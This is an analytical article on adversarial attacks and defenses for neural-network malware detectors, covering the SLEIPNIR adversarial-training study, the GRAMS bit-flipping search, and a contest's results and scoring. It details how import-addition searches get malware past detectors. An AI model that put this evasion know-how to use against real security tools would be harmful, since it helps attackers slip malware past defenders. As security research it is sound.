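Al-Dujaili and colleagues named their training program SLEIPNIR, after the horse in Norse mythology, because mathematicians call this kind of min-max problem a saddle-point problem. For each kind of file, they used 11,400 records for training, 3,800 for tuning and 3,800 for testing. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and about seven million weights, nearly all in the first layer.

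Each batch had 16 files, half of them malicious, and the inner maximizer ran for 50 steps on the malicious ones. In the published code, the altered malware records replace the originals, so the network trains on an original only when the maximizer returns it unchanged. Training ran for up to 150 passes through the data, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues kept the weights with the lowest loss on the tuning files.

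The organizers trained six detectors: a natural model, one with each of the four inner maximizers, and one with Grosse's method. Each correctly classified between 90.8% and 92.1% of the unaltered test files. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate, followed by its evasion rates, in percent.

| Trained with | False positives | Unaltered | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
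| Nothing (natural) | 8.2 | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 9.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 11.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 8.2 | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 9.1 | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Grosse | 4.3 | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The natural model caught about 92% of unaltered malware, but only about 11 of the 3,800 files under each of four of the five attacks. The fifth attack, BCA, got 41.7% of the files past the model. A likely reason for its lower rate is that it tends to get stuck. Adding one import at a time doesn't explain the difference, since Grosse's method does the same and reached 99.7%.

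Training with rFGSM gave the best protection. The resulting detector missed between 5.7% and 7.0% of malware, whether unaltered or altered by the study's own four methods. It missed 35.0% of malware altered by Grosse's method, or 1,330 files. It also wrongly flagged about 450 of the 3,800 benign files, compared with about 310 for the natural model. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that altered malware can resemble benign programs, so a network trained to flag it will also flag more benign programs.

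Some of rFGSM's advantage over the other trained detectors may come from flagging more files of every kind, benign as well as malicious, since the study did not compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate. That can't explain much of the drop from 99.7% to 7.0%, though.

The detector trained with Grosse's method shifted in the other direction, raising about half as many false alarms as the natural model but missing 14.0% of unaltered malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the method ignoring the malicious output. That explanation works only if their version used raw scores, because two probabilities that add up to 1 can't move independently. Another possible explanation is that the method stops altering a record as soon as the network classifies it as benign, so the network trains on milder alterations.

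Every detector did well against the method it had trained with, but that is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks. The detector trained with BCA missed 7.9% of malware under BCA but 99.5% under dFGSM. BCA training may even have led the network to exploit a weakness in BCA's search. If the largest gradient falls on an import the malware already has, BCA gets stuck and the loss stays low, even though the network is no harder to fool by other means.

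### Counting the blind spots

Al-Dujaili and colleagues wanted a way to predict robustness during training, without running every attack. They describe a blind spot as a region where the network's decision boundary is inaccurate because it had no training examples there. Their coverage measure is the share of all legal malware versions that an inner maximizer $\mathcal{A}$ produces in training:

$$\mathcal{N}_{BS}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{y\,|S^*_{\mathcal{A}}(x)|}{2^{\,m-x^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{1}}}\right].$$

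Here $S^*_{\mathcal{A}}(x)$ is the set of versions that method $\mathcal{A}$ produces from record $x$, and $x^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{1}$ is the number of imports in that record. The factor $y$ removes benign files, whose label is 0. The denominator is the number of legal versions, which is so large that the share is practically zero for any method. The organizers instead counted the distinct malware records used in training and divided by the count for natural training. They tracked these records with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks, with a small chance of error, whether an item has occurred before.

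They argued that a detector with a higher count is more robust. The table below compares their coverage values with the mean and highest evasion rates over the five attacks, calculated from their results.

| Trained with | Coverage | Mean evasion rate | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 4.0 | 12.1% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 3.5 | 28.9% | 68.4% |
| dFGSM | 2.6 | 32.3% | 99.2% |
| Grosse | 1.6 | 41.2% | 69.3% |
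| BCA | 1.0 | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Nothing (natural) | 1.0 | 88.1% | 99.7% |

The mean evasion rate rises as coverage falls, with a correlation of −0.91. The highest evasion rate matters more against an attacker who can choose the method, but its correlation with coverage is weaker, at −0.76. With only six detectors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so only the correlation with the mean rate qualifies. dFGSM is a clear exception, since it had more coverage than Grosse's method but a much worse highest evasion rate.

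Six detectors trained on the same data, apparently once each, are weak evidence for a general rule. Adding imports at random would also give high coverage without much robustness, because it would produce a new record nearly every time, but few of these records would raise the loss by much. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the measure does not capture where the altered records lie in relation to benign files.

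The values are suspiciously low, since random rounding should produce far more than four versions of each record over 150 passes. The published code suggests two possible reasons. First, it saves the count whenever the tuning loss improves, so the reported value may cover only the passes up to the best one. A detector that took longer to train would then score higher for that reason alone. Second, and more seriously, the counter may treat different records as the same. To recognize repeats, the code converts each record to text with NumPy, a Python numerical library that by default shortens any list of more than 1,000 numbers to its first three and last three. Unless another part of the program changed that setting, the counter could tell apart at most 64 records ($2^6$), and the coverage values would mean very little. Only a rerun could settle this. The organizers did not use the measure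 in the contest, and ALFA-group's README told entrants they could ignore that part of the code.

### Attacking one's own model

A white-box attack can fail because its search missed a weakness in the detector, so the highest evasion rate in each row of the results is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve. If Al-Dujaili and colleagues had left out Grosse's method, the highest rate would have been 27.4% instead of 99.2% for the dFGSM detector, and 7.0% instead of 35.0% for the rFGSM detector.

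Designers who test their own model are also likely to use attacks that resemble their defense. In the 2018 experiment, the same four procedures served as both attacks and defenses, and all five attacks follow the gradient from the unaltered record. The experiment could not rule out that an outsider with less access but a different kind of search would do better.

Before the contest, the evidence favored random rounding. Al-Dujaili and colleagues concluded that randomization was the most effective ingredient, and they hoped further work would lead to fully resistant detectors. The 35.0% was the main reason for doubt, and later attacks supported that doubt. In Verwer and colleagues' tests, the contest winners' own search got between 42.4% and 63.6% of malware past an rFGSM-trained detector. A newer attack in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025)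 had a 99.45% success rate against an rFGSM-trained detector that used different training data.

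## The winners' search method and their own tests

Verwer and colleagues at TU Delft changed only the inner maximizer in the organizers' training program, replacing it with a search they named Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-bit Search (GRAMS). GRAMS uses the gradient to choose which imports to add, then runs the detector on the resulting record and keeps the additions only if the loss has risen. In the team's white-box tests, one version of GRAMS got 61.7% of malware past a detector trained with rFGSM and 90.8% past one trained with BGA, but only 16.0% past the type of detector the team later submitted.

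### Why a gradient can point the wrong way

The gradient's estimate for a small change can be wrong for a whole import. Suppose a piece of malware lacks the import $x$, and its score depends on $x$ as follows, with a score above zero meaning malware:

$$s = 1 - x + 4\max(0,\, x - 0.5).$$

At $x = 0$ the score falls as $x$ grows, so a search that follows the gradient adds the import. But adding it moves $x$ to 1, where the score is 2, and the detector rates the file as more likely to be malicious than before. Allowing fractions during the search doesn't help, because the lowest score, 0.5, is at $x = 0.5$, and in a real record $x$ is always 0 or 1.

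The safe alternative to using the gradient is to try each addition and measure the loss. For malware with 100 imports, choosing a single import this way takes 22,661 runs of the network, and Verwer and colleagues found that a search sometimes needs hundreds of flips before it stops improving. Trying every set of eight missing imports would take about $1.7 \times 10^{30}$ runs. GRAMS uses the gradient despite its errors because it gives an estimate for every bit at once.

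BCA and Grosse's method change at most one bit per step. In ALFA-group's 2018 code, a run of 50 steps can change at most 49 bits, because the first step only evaluates the starting record. That was enough for Grosse's method to get nearly all malware past the natural model. The limit probably matters more against a hardened detector, where an attack may need many more additions.

Speed also matters because adversarial training repeats the search for every batch. With 15,200 malicious records in batches of eight, one pass through the data (an epoch) can require 1,900 searches.

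### Doubling and halving the step

The basic version of GRAMS is topk, which shares its name with a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch that returns the $k$ largest numbers in a list. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every bit.
2. Set the gradient to zero for each import the malware had originally, so that the search cannot remove it.
3. Flip the $k$ bits whose gradients are largest in absolute value. At the start, $k$ is 8.
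4. Run the detector on the new record. If the loss has risen, keep the record and double $k$. Otherwise, return to the previous record and halve $k$.
5. Repeat until a flip of a single bit fails.

Five successes in a row allow up to 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 = 248 flips, compared with five for a method that flips one bit at a time. After $n$ successes the limit is $8(2^n - 1)$, so twelve successes would be enough to add every function in the data.

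The search also ends quickly. After five successes, $k$ is 256, and if nothing more works, nine failures bring it below 1 and end the search after 14 steps. The organizers' methods ran for a fixed 50 steps. Verwer and colleagues set no limit on the number of steps, and they accepted the first improvement at each step because this was faster than looking for the best $k$.

They describe the end point as a local optimum, a record that no small change can improve. This is only loosely true, because the last step of the search tests only the bit with the largest gradient, and changing one of the thousands of others might still raise the loss.

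### A search with a failed step

Suppose a piece of malware scores 12, where a lower score means a higher loss. It lacks six imports, A to F, and adding them would lower the score by 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. Hardly any program has more than four of the six, so the detector has also learned to add 8 points for each one beyond the fourth. To keep the example small, $k$ starts at 2.

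| Step | $k$ | Additions tested | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A, B | 1 | kept |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E, F | 7 | rejected |
| 3 | 2 | C, D | −6 | kept |
| 4 | 4 | E, F (no others left) | 7 | rejected |
| 5 | 2 | E, F | 7 | rejected |
| 6 | 1 | E | 0 | rejected, search ends |

The gradient before step 2 does not reflect the extra points, because they begin only with the fifth import. Measuring the loss reveals the problem, and the search then takes a smaller step that gets the malware past the detector. No other combination of the six imports scores below −6.

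dFGSM would fail here. It would raise all six bits together and finish with each at 0.68, where the score is about −1.6. Rounding then turns all six into 1s, which gives a score of 7, and the detector flags the file.

A one-bit search would also find A, B, C and D, in five steps instead of six. Doubling saves time only when the attack requires many additions.

### Keeping the bits at 0 or 1

The example assumes that the search picks only bits that can still move in the direction that raises the loss. The algorithm printed by Verwer and colleagues does not ensure this. It adds or subtracts at each chosen position according to the sign of the gradient, so an import the search has already added can go from 1 to 2, and a missing one can go from 0 to −1. None of the printed steps bring these values back into range. The accompanying text says that GRAMS searches only binary records and makes $k$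 valid flips each time, so the actual program must have handled this, but the paper does not explain how.

Among the organizers' older methods, dFGSM and rFGSM clip values to the range from 0 to 1, while BGA and BCA toggle the chosen bits.

Either approach would affect how GRAMS performs. With clipping, imports already added could keep their large gradients and take up places among the top $k$ without changing anything. If the ranking never changed, five successful steps would then add 128 imports instead of 248. A failed step would also be hard to recover from, because the halved $k$ would select only imports the record already had.

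Toggling allowed the search to remove imports it had just added. Verwer and colleagues acknowledge that bits can flip back and forth, and they rely on the changing value of $k$ to break the cycle.

### Eight records at once

PyTorch processes records much more efficiently in a batch than one by one, so GRAMS alters all eight malicious records in a batch together. Each record has its own gradient and best version, but all eight share one value of $k$, which doubles if a step improves any of them.

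If a step with $k = 8$ raises the loss on one record and lowers it on another, the search saves the new version of the first record only. It then tries 16 flips on both, although the second may have needed a smaller step. The search tries smaller steps on the second record later, when the first stops improving and $k$ comes down. Verwer and colleagues list this as a side effect that needs further study.

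At the end, GRAMS returns the best version of each record, even if those versions come from different steps. This mixing has no downside with the network in the organizers' code, because that network evaluates each record independently of the others in its batch.

The text and the printed algorithm differ on which records move to their new versions. In the text, only the improved records move. In the printed algorithm, one improvement moves the entire batch, including records whose loss has fallen. Both keep the best versions found, but the printed algorithm continues the search from worse positions for some records.

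### Random jumps and benign starting points

The second version, topk+, is designed to escape points where topk gets stuck. It runs topk to the end, then makes a random jump by multiplying each gradient by a random number and flipping the top bits, with the number of flips chosen at random from 1 to 20. It repeats these jumps until ten in a row have failed to improve any record in the batch, then runs topk again from the best records found. If none of the jumps has helped, this last run starts where the first one ended and probably gains little. The team made only one round of jumps per batch because further rounds added too little for the time they took.

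The third version, topkr, restarts topk from different records. Verwer and colleagues first tried adding imports at random, which worked poorly. One likely reason is that the resulting records don't resemble any real program. For example, the random start in ALFA-group's code gives each missing import a 50% chance of being added, so a typical file would gain more than 11,000 imports.

The team therefore generated synthetic records that resembled benign ones. For each import $j$, they calculated the share $p_j$ of benign training files that have it, then set that bit to 1 with probability $p_j$, independently of all the others:

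$$P(z) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p_j^{\,z_j}(1-p_j)^{1-z_j}.$$

This reproduces how common each import is but not which imports occur together. If half of all benign programs import two functions as a pair and the other half import neither, half of the synthetic records will have one without the other.

Detectors classified many of the synthetic records as malicious. The team drew 20,000 records and ran them through five models it had already trained with GRAMS. It kept the 3,800 (19%) that at least three models classified as benign. The attack track also had exactly 3,800 malware files, so the team may have stopped at the number it needed.

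For each batch, topkr first runs topk from the original malware. It then runs it ten more times from synthetic records combined with the malware's own imports, and returns the best version of each file. The combined records are legal because they only add imports to the malware.

Restarts can find weaknesses that the other two versions cannot. In the earlier example of two imports $a$ and $b$ that lower the score only when added together, the gradient at the unaltered record points away from both. The random numbers in topk+ change the order in which it considers the imports, but not the direction the gradient gives for each. A synthetic record that contains both $a$ and $b$ starts the search with the pair already in place, so the search doesn't have to add either one alone.

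### What the team's own tests found

Verwer and colleagues trained one detector with each version of GRAMS, another with rFGSM and another with BGA, then attacked each detector with full access to it. They ran the experiments on a 16-core processor without a graphics card. The table gives evasion rates in percent.

| Trained with | Unaltered | rFGSM | topk | topk+ | topkr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
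| rFGSM | 7.2 | 8.0 | 42.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| BGA | 6.3 | 19.9 | 53.8 | 62.9 | 90.8 |
| topk | 5.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 22.2 |
| topk+ | 8.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| topkr | 16.3 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

The rFGSM attack raises the miss rate of the rFGSM-trained detector by less than one percentage point, but topk raises it by 35 points and topk+ by 56. Testing with rFGSM alone therefore makes the detector look more robust than it is, because rFGSM fails to find altered records that the other two attacks find.

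The results are clearer after subtracting the malware that each detector misses even when it is unaltered. Topkr raises the miss rate by 54.5 percentage points for the rFGSM-trained detector, 84.5 for the BGA-trained one, 16.9 for the topk-trained one and 7.9 for the topk+-trained one. For the topkr-trained detector, the miss rate rises by only 1.9 points, from 16.3% to 18.2%. That detector has a higher evasion rate under topkr than the topk+-trained one, but it would have missed nearly all of the same malware unaltered.

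The F1 scores help explain its high miss rate. If the test set had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, as the training data did, then F1 depends on the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$ as follows:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r+f}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{2r}{F_1} - 1 - r.$$

Verwer and colleagues do not report false-positive rates in this test, but the formula gives an estimate for each detector.

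| Trained with | F1, unaltered | F1, rFGSM attack | Lowest F1 under any attack tested | Estimated false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.502 | 8.5% |
| BGA | 0.911 | 0.834 | 0.152 | 12% |
| topk | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 11% |
| topk+ | 0.907 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 11% |
| topkr | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.878 | 4% |

By this estimate, the topkr-trained detector misses the most malware but raises less than half as many false alarms as any other detector trained with GRAMS. This may be because topkr starts from benign-looking records. Many of its altered records probably end up so close to real benign files that a network cannot flag the altered records without also flagging the benign files, so the network may have learned to call more of both benign.

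Shorter training is another possible explanation, and the test cannot separate its effect from that of the method. The other four detectors trained for 50 epochs, but the one trained with topkr completed only 30, probably because each of its batches required eleven searches instead of one. With 20 more epochs, it might have missed less malware.

The comparison also favors GRAMS in two ways. Three of the detectors had trained on attacks from the same family as every strong attack in the table, and the team left out Grosse's method, which had been the most damaging attack on the organizers' rFGSM-trained detector. The 16.0% for topk+ is therefore a lower limit on what a white-box attacker could achieve. The evidence against the rFGSM- and BGA-trained detectors is stronger, because a successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

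### Choosing what to submit

For the attack track, the team chose topkr. Verwer and colleagues write that it outperformed all other methods, which is true for four of the five detectors. Against the rFGSM-trained detector, topk+ did slightly better, with 63.6% to topkr's 61.7%. But topk+ was far behind against the BGA-trained detector, and an attacker who does not know the target has good reason to prefer the method that works on more kinds of detector. The team also plotted the altered records on a self-organizing map, which places similar records near each other. The topkr records seemed to reach deepest into the benign region, though Verwer and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from the map.

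The choice for the defense track was closer. The topk-trained detector had the lowest miss rate on unaltered malware and did at least as well as the topk+-trained detector against every attack except topkr. Under topkr, it missed 22.2% of malware, while the topk+-trained detector missed 16.0%, the lowest rate of the five detectors. Verwer and colleagues chose topk+ because it did better against topkr, their own best attack.

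The team does not discuss the case for the topkr-trained detector, which had the highest worst-case F1, at 0.878 compared with 0.863 for topk+. The announced rules scored defenses by F1 under the most damaging attack, so this detector had a small advantage on the team's own figures. However, according to ALFA-group's README, the organizers would choose the attacks, and the team had no reason to expect them to choose one as strong as topkr. Under rFGSM, the only attack in the table from outside the team, topk+ led by 0.905 to 0.889. The table appears to be based on one training run per detector, so differences this small could be due to chance.

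The 16.0% does not apply exactly to the submitted detector, because the team spent more computing time training that version. Verwer and colleagues do not say which model or models they ran topkr against to produce the records they submitted for the attack. In the local tests, topkr altered the records separately for each target, but the contest required one fixed set of records for all targets.

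## Attacks against unknown defenses

The organizers ran four sets of altered malware against five submitted detectors that the attackers had never seen, and against an undefended network. GRAMS did best, with evasion rates from 2.0% to 44.3% on the five detectors. But in 17 of the 20 pairings of attack and detector, more malware would have evaded detection unaltered.

Attackers and defenders had already competed in this way at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, although Verwer and colleagues believed it had never been done. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe that contest, in which every submitted attack on image classifiers faced every submitted defense. They argue that such a contest cannot prove a defense is robust, but tests it much better than its own designers would, because independent teams are trying to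 win.

### The four submissions

The winners submitted records made with topkr, the version of GRAMS that restarts its search from benign-looking records. The other teams released no code, and Verwer and colleagues describe each of those teams' methods in a sentence or two.

The Elastic-Net Attack (ENA) adapts a known attack on image classifiers. The standard version looks for an altered input $\bar{x}$ that minimizes

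$$c\,g(\bar{x}) + \beta\lVert\bar{x}-x\rVert_1 + \lVert\bar{x}-x\rVert_2^2,$$

where $g$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer, and $c$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. The other two terms penalize large changes, one through the sum of the absolute changes and the other through the sum of their squares. For import records the two sums are equal, since each added import contributes 1 to both, so the penalty simply grows with the number of additions. ENA's team trained a separate network, called a generator, to produce the alterations for a whole batch. It is unknown whether they kept the penalty.

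The remaining two attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator trains against a discriminator network. In the Additive GAN Attack (AGA), the discriminator learned to tell benign records from malicious ones, while the generator learned to alter records by adding imports. Verwer and colleagues write that the generator turned benign data into malicious data, presumably a slip, since the attack needs the opposite. GAN with Tips (GwT) used a GAN with changes that its team did not specify.

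A trained generator can alter a record in one pass, whereas GRAMS has to search again for each batch. But the generator learns to exploit the network it trained against, so if that network is an ordinary detector, the altered records may not evade a hardened one.

### How much malware got through

The table gives evasion rates in percent. It omits a baseline detector trained with rFGSM, whose printed evasion rates conflict with its F1 scores.

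| Detector | Type | Unaltered | GRAMS | ENA | AGA | GwT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | no defense | 6.9 | 93.9 | 84.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| AME-AT | attentive mixture of experts | 5.8 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RC | random choice of training attacks | 6.8 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRAMS | winners' adversarially trained network | 8.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NNWC | non-negative weights | 10.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
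| NNNN | non-negative weights, larger network | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A mixture of experts combines several networks and weights each one according to the input. RC chose at random among the GRAMS variants, rFGSM and BGA, probably during training, though the description could also mean that it chose among finished models.

All four attacks worked well on the undefended network. GwT got every file past it, and AGA got 94.2% past. Against each of the five defenses, both had an evasion rate of 0.0%, meaning at most one of the 3,800 files got through. GRAMS got about 1,680 files past AME-AT but only 76 past NNNN. It had the highest evasion rate of the four attacks on every defense. This agrees with TU Delft's announcement, which called GRAMS the most successful at fooling competitors' detectors.

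Compared with unaltered malware, though, GRAMS increased evasion only against AME-AT and RC, and ENA did so only against AME-AT. This comparison assumes that the organizers measured the evasion rate of unaltered malware on the same files that the attackers altered. Verwer and colleagues treat the figures as comparable, but ALFA-group's README describes a plan to test detectors and attacks on separate sets of files.

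### Why altering malware often backfired

In the winners' white-box tests, no attack did worse than leaving the malware unaltered. GRAMS keeps a change only if it raises the loss of the network under attack, so at worst it returns the original record. In the contest, this safeguard applied only to the network the team had used to prepare its records. A change that raised that network's loss could still lower the loss of the real target.

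NNNN and NNWC were meant to be monotone, which would mean that adding imports could hurt the attacker but never help. NNNN missed about 205 of the 3,800 unaltered files, but only 76 after GRAMS altered them. If NNNN was monotone, it would have missed those 76 without the attack too, and the attack's only effect was to expose about 129 files that NNNN would otherwise have missed.

Adversarial training can have a similar effect for a different reason. A detector trained on many altered malware records may learn to treat unusual combinations of imports as suspicious. It might miss a malicious file with few suspicious imports, then detect it after an attacker adds a combination that hardly any real program has.

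Verwer and colleagues suggest that AGA and GwT failed because many of the altered records ended up far from any real program, in the extreme case as a record of all 1s. An undefended network might classify that record as benign because nothing like it appeared in training, but a hardened one soon learns to flag it. This would explain why AGA and GwT failed even on malware that the defenses missed in its original form. Verwer and colleagues do not report how many imports either attack added, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

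Attackers who can query the target avoid much of this problem, because they can test the original file first and leave it unchanged if it already evades detection. The malware contest allowed no queries. A contest on image classifiers held the year before allowed attacks up to 1,000 queries per sample, according to the rules on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* page.

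### A score that rewards doing nothing

The organizers ranked attacks by their lowest evasion rate against any defense. By that measure, GRAMS scored 2.0% and unaltered malware scored 5.4%. Verwer and colleagues acknowledge that a team could have won by returning the malware unchanged.

No legal attack could have beaten that entry. If NNNN is monotone, additions cannot get more than 5.4% of the malware past it. An attack's lowest rate can't exceed its rate on NNNN, so the 5.4% achieved by doing nothing was the best possible score.

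Unaltered malware would still have ranked above GRAMS if the two non-negative detectors had been excluded, because its lowest rate on the other three is 5.8%, compared with 4.7% for GRAMS. Subtracting each detector's rate for unaltered malware before ranking would not have changed this order either, as long as the lowest result decided the ranking. Unaltered malware would then score 0, and GRAMS would score −7.1 percentage points because of its result on NNWC.

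The organizers of the NIPS contest ranked attacks by how often they fooled the defenses, which is the same as ranking by average success rate if every attack faces the same images and defenses. Ranked this way, GRAMS would lead with 16.4%, followed by ENA with 8.6% and unaltered malware with 7.4%. But the average gives an attack credit for malware that the detector would have missed anyway. It also depends on which detectors are included. With the undefended network as a sixth target, GwT would average 16.7% and AGA 15.7%, far above unaltered malware at 7.3%, although neither attack works on any defense.

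A better score would count only files that a detector flags in their original form but misses after the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) similarly recommends that researchers testing a defense record, for each input, whether any attack succeeded, instead of comparing the overall success rates of different attacks.

The published totals limit the number of new evasions but don't identify the files. For example, AME-AT missed 5.8% of unaltered malware and 44.3% under GRAMS, so new evasions make up between 38.5% and 44.3% of all files. There can be no new evasions on a monotone detector. The table below gives the three measures for the five defenses, in percent.

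| Entry | Lowest rate | Average rate | Average share of new evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMS | 2.0 | 16.4 | 11.8 to 15.2 |
| ENA | 1.6 | 8.6 | 4.8 to 7.7 |
| AGA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GwT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unaltered malware | 5.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

GRAMS comes first on new evasions even if its true figure is at the bottom of its range and ENA's is at the top. The flaw in the official measure therefore did not produce the wrong winner, though it could have if a team had noticed it.

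Scoring attacks by their average number of new evasions across detectors suits an attacker who sends the same program to many organizations with different detectors. Ideally, the average would give more weight to the detectors that more organizations use. An attacker who expects to face NNNN is better off not modifying the malware. That is useful to know about NNNN, but a contest meant to encourage better attacks should not award a prize for leaving malware unmodified.

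### Whether attacks transfer between defenses

Verwer and colleagues conclude that attacks do not seem to transfer to different defenses, although other research had found that they transfer between different classifiers. The results for AGA and GwT fit this conclusion, but GRAMS got 44.3% of files past AME-AT and 27.2% past RC, and ENA got 29.6% past AME-AT. Those rates are four to eight times the rates for unaltered malware.

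The low rates on NNNN and NNWC are not failures of transfer, since even an attacker with full access could not have gained anything by adding imports. A blind attack could have worked on the other three detectors. GRAMS worked on two of them and failed on the one most closely related to it, which the team behind GRAMS had trained with topk+. If attacks failed because defenses differed from one another, GRAMS should have done best on that detector, so the results fit better with some defenses being stronger than others.

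RC is weaker evidence of transfer than AME-AT because the winning team may have built it as well. Its training used the GRAMS variants, which that team had invented for the contest, and TU Delft's announcement refers to the team's defense "submissions" in the plural. But training against those variants should have made RC harder for GRAMS to evade, and GRAMS still got 27.2% of files past it.

None of these figures measures how much an attacker loses by not knowing the target, which would require running the same search on the same detector with and without access to it. The closest comparison is for the winners' own defense, where topkr reached 16.0% as a white-box attack in local tests and 4.7% in the contest. Verwer and colleagues attribute the difference both to the unknown target and to the extra computing time they spent training the submitted detector. They report no white-box GRAMS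 results for AME-AT or RC.

Earlier research on images had found, according to Kurakin and colleagues, that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples also fool another model, depending on the models involved. An attacker can improve the odds by preparing examples against several models at once, since an example that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the attack that won both attack tracks at the NIPS contest. Its untargeted version, designed to cause any wrong answer, used eight classifiers, including adversarially trained ones. The GRAMS team took a related approach, keeping only starting records that at least three of its five hardened networks classified as benign.

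Verwer and colleagues conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the defense should prepare against a defended model. Carlini and colleagues give similar advice, noting that strongly adversarially trained networks have worked well as stand-ins for an unknown target. The contest supports this only weakly, because the attacks differed in method as well as in the model they were probably prepared against. A fairer test would run GRAMS once against a natural model and once against a hardened one, then try both sets of records on the same defenses.

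If AGA and GwT targeted an undefended model, their 0.0% is also weak evidence for the defenses. Carlini and colleagues consider it the bare minimum for a defense to resist attackers who ignore it, and say this in no way suggests that the defense will withstand further attacks.

### When a blind attack beats a white-box one

The organizers also ran three older attacks on each submitted detector, with full access to it. The next table compares their evasion rates, in percent, with those of the best blind attack, which was GRAMS in every case.

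| Detector | Unaltered | rFGSM, white-box | BGA, white-box | Grosse, white-box | GRAMS, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AME-AT | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 |
| RC | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 27.2 |
| GRAMS | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| NNWC | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| NNNN | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

On AME-AT, two of the white-box attacks gained nothing and the third gained half a percentage point, or about 19 files. These results understate how easily AME-AT can be evaded, because an attacker with full access can submit the same records as a blind attacker. For at least 38% of the files, the blind attack GRAMS had found a version that evaded AME-AT where Grosse's method had failed. Verwer and colleagues call it surprising that GRAMS did better on AME-AT and RC without knowing them, but they do not explain it.

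A likely reason is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples even though such examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. They list several warning signs, including a black-box attack, which doesn't use the target's gradients, succeeding more often than white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that adversarial examples prepared on another model are particularly effective against masked gradients, because the attacker doesn't need the target's gradients.

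The earlier example of imports $a$ and $b$, which lower the malice score only when added together, shows how this can happen. A white-box search that follows the gradient adds neither. A blind attacker might practice on a different detector, where each import lowers the score by itself. The attacker's search would then add both, and the altered record would evade the original detector too.

A mixture of experts could mask its gradients in a similar way. Suppose the detector's score is $f(x) = \sum_k g_k(x) f_k(x)$, where $f_k$ is the score from expert $k$ and $g_k$ is that expert's weight. Its gradient is

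$$\nabla f = \sum_k g_k \nabla f_k + \sum_k f_k \nabla g_k.$$

If one expert has nearly all the weight and small changes to the record do not alter that, the second sum is close to zero, so the gradient describes only the dominant expert. It does not show that adding many imports would shift the weight to a more lenient expert. Whether AME-AT behaved this way is unknown, because its team published no details of the network.

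NNNN and NNWC produced equally flat results under white-box attack, but for another reason. On a monotone detector, the gradient correctly indicates that the attacker has nothing to gain, so the search returns the original record. The blind results support this explanation, since GRAMS did worse than unaltered malware against both detectors.

Another of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, an attack that sometimes fails despite having no limit on the size of its changes, does not apply to the contest. They expect such an attack to succeed every time because it could replace one image with another. Attackers in the contest can only add imports, so they cannot replace malware with a typical benign record, because the original imports remain. A white-box success rate below 100% is therefore not a sign of gradient masking here.

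There are also reasons to doubt the masking explanation for AME-AT. Athalye and colleagues caution that their warning signs may not fit every case, and believe one careful form of adversarial training for images does not mask gradients. Kurakin and colleagues, however, say that adversarial training often masks gradients unintentionally.

The white-box attacks may also have been too weak. *Square Attack* (2019) presents a search that only queries the model, yet it outperformed white-box attacks on adversarially trained classifiers of handwritten digits. In the winners' own tests, topk and rFGSM both followed the gradient, but topk got far more malware past the rFGSM-trained detector, so the gradient must have been useful and rFGSM must have used it poorly. The attacks on AME-AT may likewise have made poor use of a useful gradient. One result suggests otherwise, since Grosse's method got 35.0%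 of malware past the organizers' own rFGSM-trained detector in 2018 but only 6.3% past AME-AT.

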